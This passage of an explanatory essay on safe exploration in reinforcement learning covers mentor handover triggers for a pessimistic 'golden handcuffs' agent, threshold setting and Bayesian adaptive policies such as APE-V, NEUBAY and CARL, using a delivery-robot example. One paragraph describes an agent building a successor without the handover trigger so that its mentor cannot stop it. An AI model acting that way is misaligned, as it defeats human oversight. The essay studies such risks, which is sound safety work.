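Ebtekar and Cohen require only that the mentor know a safe action, but in an unfamiliar state the mentor may not know one. Suppose the robot could always stop, for a value of 2, and its mentor sometimes mistakes the passage for a safe one. If the mentor picks "return" with probability q and "press on" otherwise, handing over control has an expected value of 6q − 50(1 − q). This is better than stopping only if q is above about 93%.

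*SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a recovery policy with this weakness for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The policy was trained for 3 million steps from starting positions randomised to imitate failures, and the experiments used the version saved after 2 million, which was still unreliable. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds, but warns that a test on states the designer picks may be too easy, because a learning agent can get into states the designer left out, such as lying face down.

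Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may avoid a complicated disaster without being able to recognise the steps that lead to it. This is a reason to let mentors choose actions rather than ask them to veto the agent's choices. Letting mentors choose helps less when the agent has already taken some of those steps, because the mentor then has to act in a situation it would never have created. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as an open problem. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues give guarantees that are also relative to the mentor, and they suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe.

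### Known danger and unfamiliarity

A familiar state can also have a low value. If a thousand recordings showed that a corridor led to an unavoidable loss of 12, V(s) would be −12 there. With θ = 0, the trigger would fire even though the robot might already have learned the best action.

The golden handcuffs agent avoids confusing known danger with unfamiliarity because its real rewards are never negative. A familiar disaster can lower its value to 0 but not to −1, so the trigger fires only if the agent considers negative rewards possible. The agent therefore keeps control in a familiar state with poor prospects. An ordinary robot could make a similar distinction with separate thresholds for predicted risk and uncertainty, as in *SEVI*. The designer can then decide whether known danger should also lead to a handover.

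### Setting the threshold

In the robot example, the trigger fires only if the penalty in u exceeds the highest unpenalised Q-value there minus θ. With θ = 0, the penalty must exceed 9. If the estimate for "press on" had been correct, a penalty above 5 would have been enough. The more an agent overrates the action it rates highest, the larger the penalty must be, so the designer has to set the penalty and the threshold together.

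Held-out recordings of familiar states can show how many false alarms to expect. If 1% of those states have values below θ, a robot that makes ten decisions per second would ask for help once every ten seconds on average. The recordings do not show how often the trigger would miss an unfamiliar state.

Danesh and colleagues simulate the missing test by training a weaker novice on only a few of the training tasks and letting the original novice act as its expert on the full set. They then test each candidate policy for handing over control in this setup, where the weaker novice meets unfamiliar tasks and a better agent is available. They report that this works well for choosing between policies, and that the simple kinds of policy they considered limited the results more than the simulated test did. The designer still needs to know roughly how badly the original novice performs on the new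 tasks.

A single threshold can also make control switch back and forth every few steps, for example if the threshold is 0 and V fluctuates between −1 and 1. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) uses different conditions for taking and returning control, as the earlier system LazyDAgger did. For example, the mentor could take over when V drops below 0 and return control only once V rises above 3.

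A system can also hand over control when the value falls, rather than when it is below a set level. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that an earlier system, UniIntervene, used falling values to trigger recovery but kept its value estimates fixed while the main policy improved. The new version keeps updating the estimates and uses the same comparison to decide when to take over and when to return control. A drop from 8 to 3 could trigger a handover even though 3 is above the threshold of 0. But a robot switched on in the middle of the passage starts with a low value, so there may be no drop to detect.

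### Help that comes too late

Because V includes future rewards, a trigger can fire before the harm occurs. Suppose the golden handcuffs agent assigns a 2% probability to a permanent loss that starts k steps from now, and otherwise expects rewards of 1. With L = 199 and γ = 0.99, its value is 1 − 4 · 0.99^k, which is −1 or lower for k up to 68. A trigger that fires at −1 would therefore give the mentor 68 steps to prevent the loss.

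This early warning works only if the agent expects the danger and sees no way around it. In the corridor, V(s) is 8 because the robot can choose "keep", so the trigger does not fire before a passer-by shoves the robot into the passage. In the theory, the mentor can then act in the next step, but if the robot makes ten decisions per second, a human who needs five seconds to respond would miss 50 of them. The designer therefore needs a safe automatic action or fallback policy until the human responds.

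Ebtekar and Cohen describe a case in which even an immediate handover may fail. The agent might build a successor without the trigger, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. In principle, the safety theorem covers building a successor if that event is simple enough to describe, but Ebtekar and Cohen still list it as a problem.

### From the theory to a working agent

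No computer can run the golden handcuffs agent, because its value estimates depend on every environment that a program can generate. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments and say that tests are needed to find out whether it can be both safe and useful. Restricting the agent to environments and events that programs can compute quickly, as Cohen and Hutter do, makes it computable in principle but still very slow.

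Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, since some research suggests that these networks also favour simple explanations. That preference alone would not secure the safety theorem's guarantee, which depends on the agent continuing to assign some probability to disaster after every simple new event. If a network's predictions drift towards the average of its training data in unfamiliar states, as Kang and colleagues found, V(u) might settle near 8, the usual value in a corridor, and the handover would not be triggered. A practical version would need a separate source of pessimism that reliably lowers the values of unfamiliar states.

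### When the new thing is harmless

The imagined loss of −L applies to good surprises as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may never reach outcomes that require abilities no mentor has. A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentors with familiar actions. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Their agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

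For new actions, a mentor has to set the precedent. The golden handcuffs agent can cause an event for the nth time only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K − constant)

where K is again the length of the program that recognises the event. If the right-hand side is 100, the mentors must have caused the event at least nine times before the agent can do so itself. More adventurous mentors would give it more freedom, but someone first has to establish that their choices are safe. If L is large enough and no mentor ever uses the passage, the delivery robot will not use it either, even if it is the quickest safe route.

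## Adapting instead of staying pessimistic

A delivery robot that never enters the passage never learns whether the passage is safe. If a passer-by pushes it in, every step brings new evidence, such as the slope of the floor or an echo from the walls. A fixed policy ignores this evidence because it responds to a given state the same way, no matter how often that response has failed.

Ni and colleagues argue that a fixed pessimistic policy is the wrong goal for an agent that can keep learning after deployment. They think the agent needs to remember what has happened since deployment, sometimes try actions the data do not support, and correct itself when those actions fail. It could adapt by conditioning on its history, planning with a learned model, or updating its parameters during use.

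### Several environments fit the same data

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) supplies the formal basis for this view, and Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, apply it to offline learning. A limited dataset D usually fits many environments, which behave alike in the recorded states and differ elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives each candidate environment M a probability:

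P(M | D) ∝ P(M) · P(D | M)

P(M) is the candidate's probability before the agent sees any data. If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in M, the Bayesian objective is

maximise over π: average of J_M(π) for M drawn from P(M | D)

A fully pessimistic agent replaces the average with the minimum over all plausible M.

The Bayesian objective amounts to a game in which an environment M is drawn at the start of each episode and the agent has to do well without knowing which one it is in. Because the agent sees its state s but not M, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), even if the real environment is fully observable. This is called an epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

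The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the history. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the agent can compress its history into one weight per candidate environment, which it updates after every step:

new weight of M ∝ old weight of M · P_M(r, s′ | s, a)

A candidate loses weight when it gave a low probability to what just happened. Learning during use therefore starts from the probabilities learned from the dataset, as *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes.

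### A probing step in the passage

Suppose two environments fit the delivery robot's data. In the first, which has 95% probability, there is a staircase ahead. In the second, the passage ahead is clear, but the way back leads into an open lift shaft. The robot can also emit a sound pulse, for a reward of −1, and the echo reveals which environment it is in. The echo fades before the robot moves, so the robot is then back in u.

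| Policy in u | Staircase ahead (95%) | Lift shaft behind (5%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 6 | −50 | 3.2 | −50 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Press on | −50 | 9 | −47.05 | −50 |
| Listen, then choose | 5 | 8 | 5.15 | 5 |

Of the first three policies, an agent that maximises its average return chooses to go back, which returns 3.2 on average but carries a 5% risk of falling down the shaft. An agent that maximises its worst-case return chooses to stop, which returns 2. Under the adaptive policy, the agent listens, then goes back if there is a staircase and presses on if there is not. This policy has a higher average return and a higher worst-case return than either going back or stopping.

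The robot therefore doesn't listen because it lacks a memory, not because it is pessimistic. Without a memory, a policy that listens in u would listen again whenever it was in u. A worst-case agent with a memory would listen too, because 5 is better than 2. Ni and colleagues likewise maintain that an adaptive policy can remain risk-averse.

Listening is not part of the best policy in either environment, since a robot that knew which environment it was in could avoid the penalty of 1. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* makes the general point that the best policy under uncertainty may be suboptimal in every candidate environment. Training the robot separately for each environment and picking one of the resulting policies would therefore never produce one that listens.

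### How far a fixed policy can fall behind

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the loss from not adapting can be arbitrarily large. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a chain of states and receives a reward of -1 per step until it finds the exit. The exit is equally likely to be n steps to the left or n steps to the right, and the agent cannot tell which from the data.

An adaptive agent walks n steps to the right and, if there is no exit, 2n steps back to the left end. Its average return is

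½ · (−n) + ½ · (−3n) = −2n

A fixed policy uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state, so it cannot search one side and then the other. If it always goes right, it never finds an exit on the left. Its average return is at most −n²/2. For n = 100, that bound is −5,000, compared with −200 for the adaptive agent.

The proof relies on the agent being able to walk back from a wrong guess, so that it loses only time. The agent can also recover from a wrong guess in the paper's practical example, where it has to leave a room through the one unlocked door of four. A fixed policy that picks the wrong door keeps pushing against it, while an adaptive one tries another.

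### Reweighting an ensemble during use

Tracking probabilities for whole environments takes too much computation for most tasks, so APE-V, the algorithm from the same paper, uses an ensemble of Q-functions. Each Q-function represents one candidate environment, and all start with equal weight. The policy receives the current weights as an extra input and maximises the weighted average of the Q-values.

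After each step, APE-V measures how badly each Q-function predicted the result:

error = Q(s,a) − (r + γ · expected Q(s′,a′))

APE-V then multiplies each Q-function's weight by exp(−error²) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two Q-functions start with equal weight and have errors of 0 and 2, their weights become about 98% and 2%. During training, APE-V draws the weights at random, so the policy learns to act under many beliefs.

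This test can miss a consistent error in a Q-function. Suppose a Q-function values every step of "press on" at 9. With no reward on the way and γ = 1, the test measures zero error at each step, so the Q-function keeps its weight until the robot reaches the stairs. APE-V also trains its policy and Q-functions only on recorded states, so both have to extrapolate in the passage.

In the four-door task, a photograph indicates which door is unlocked, and the agents have to interpret photographs they have not seen before. APE-V had the highest success rate, and it often succeeded when only one ensemble member had interpreted the photograph correctly.

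A conservative agent, which subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from each action's average value, did worse than a single Q-function. It tended to get stuck before it had tried any door. Suppose two Q-functions value "right" at 10 and 0, "up" at 0 and 10, and both value "stay" at 4. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0 for each movement and 4 for staying, so the agent stays. Asking for help was attractive in the digit experiments because the estimates of its value didn't disagree, and in this case the same lack of disagreement leads the agent to choose an action that achieves nothing.

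The gains were smaller elsewhere. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for the conservative agent. After training on 200, APE-V solved 31% and the conservative agent 23%. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on D4RL "relatively minor" and suggest that those datasets rarely leave several distinct possibilities to choose between.

### Bayesian learning without a penalty

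Earlier Bayesian methods often kept some explicit pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) removes it, and first illustrates the idea with two slot machines. The data show that machine A pays out half the time but contain nothing about machine B. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty plays A forever, while a Bayesian agent tries B briefly and then sticks with the better machine.

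Suppose the trial takes 10 of 100 plays and always identifies the better machine. If B pays 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent wins 90 times on average instead of 50. If B pays 10% of the time, the agent wins 46 times on average. The possible gain is ten times the possible loss, but only because a bad play does so little harm.

Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment. For each simulated trial it picks one model and keeps it until the end, and the agent, which has a memory, learns to do well across all of them. The trials often run for hundreds of steps, which limits the overestimation that pessimism would otherwise control. The training target for a trial of H steps is

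r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H · (estimated value of the last state)

With γ = 0.99, the last estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but less than 0.01 after 500. An inflated estimate therefore does much less harm in a long trial, if the model's predicted rewards are accurate.

NEUBAY achieved the best average score reported on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. On a dataset where a robot hand turns a pen, it raised the best score from 74.1 to 91.3. Across whole benchmarks, it trailed conservative methods. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking robots, against 83.6 for the best conservative method. In the mazes with a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best conservative method that also uses a learned model. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor behaviour or moderately broad coverage, but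 on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Ni, Derman and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible with the data alone.

Results from a version of NEUBAY without memory suggest that adaptation matters most when the agent has to find its way. On the D4RL walking robots, this version scored 75.8, not far below the 80.1 with memory, and on a second set of walking tasks it scored slightly higher than the version with memory. In the four mazes where NEUBAY succeeded at all, removing the memory cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

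The results are weaker evidence about states far from the data, because NEUBAY ends a simulated trial once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The agent practises in thinly covered states but hardly at all beyond them, so a robot pushed deep into the passage would have had little relevant practice.

### Learning under caution

CARL, Zhang and colleagues' method for ranking actions by their risk in a new environment, combines caution with adaptation. The agent first practises in many environments where accidents do no harm. It isn't told which environment it is in, so its ensemble of models learns how much outcomes can vary between environments. In the new environment, where an accident ends the episode, the agent plans cautiously and keeps training its models on what happens. It becomes less cautious as the models' predictions converge, without needing a separate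 rule to reduce its caution.

The clearest evidence comes from a simulated car that has to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. Using the same models, a planner without caution clipped the corner, while a cautious one completed the turn by driving more slowly and taking it wider. Zhang and colleagues trained the agent on cars between 0.05 and 0.1 wide. At a width of 0.2, the version of CARL that penalises predicted catastrophes was the only method that completed the turn.

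The version of CARL that only avoids low rewards was less successful. On a running robot with a disabled front foot, it reached a reward of about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same learner without any caution and about 1,400 for the version that avoids catastrophes. CARL's best results therefore depended on training data that labelled catastrophes.

Caution also failed when the new environment was too different. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the agents practised with pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. At 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every episode, although CARL kept the pole up for longer. The main score was the best of ten episodes (15 in a task with a robot hand), so an agent could crash nine times and still score well, whereas a real robot may not get a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues count the crashes separately.

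### The pessimist's reply

Listening for an echo is an unusually safe way to probe. If the robot had to creep forward to look, it might tip over the edge. Suppose it falls with probability q and a fall leaves it with −50. Probing then averages 5.15 − 55.15q, which is worse than going straight back if q is above about 3.5%. A worst-case agent would refuse to probe if it considered a fall possible. A probe is useful only if the agent can still act on what it learns, so the agent should also check that a probe leaves a way back.

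The true environment may also be missing from the candidates. Suppose the stairs are carpeted and return no echo. The robot concludes that the passage ahead is clear, continues and ends with −51. If this happens in more than about 5.6% of cases, the robot would do better on average by stopping. Further evidence cannot correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule never gives weight to an environment that started with none.

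This objection also applies to pessimistic agents that use the same candidates. A worst-case agent with a memory would also listen, hear nothing and keep going. Stopping without listening would be safe on carpeted stairs and in both environments the robot considers, but the robot would lose the benefit of listening in those two.

Adaptation by trial and error also requires the agent to survive its errors. Choosing the wrong door wastes a few steps and a bad play on a slot machine loses one reward, but a robot that falls down the stairs loses the chance to use what it has learned. Ni, Derman and colleagues partly accept this argument and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

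### When both recommend the same act

If one action is best in every candidate environment, the average-case and worst-case agents both take it, and neither has a reason to probe. This would happen in the passage if, in both environments, the way back were clear and going back were the best choice.

The two agents can also agree when the best action differs between the environments but no probe is available. If the staircase and the lift shaft were equally likely, returning would average −22 and pressing on −20.5, so both agents would stop. If a probe were safe and sacrificed little reward, both would listen, provided they could remember the result.

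The average-case and worst-case agents choose differently when a disaster is possible but unlikely. If the lift shaft had a probability of 1%, going straight back would average 5.44 and listening would average 5.03, so the average-case agent would go back. The worst-case agent would still listen. The average-case agent starts to listen once the probability exceeds 1 in 59, or about 1.7%.

That threshold depends on the size of the loss. If the agent lost 5,000 instead of 50 by falling down the shaft, the average-case agent would listen at any probability above about 0.02%. An agent that maximises an average can therefore be as cautious as a pessimist when it takes large enough losses into account. The golden handcuffs agent works this way, but it calls a mentor instead of probing for itself.
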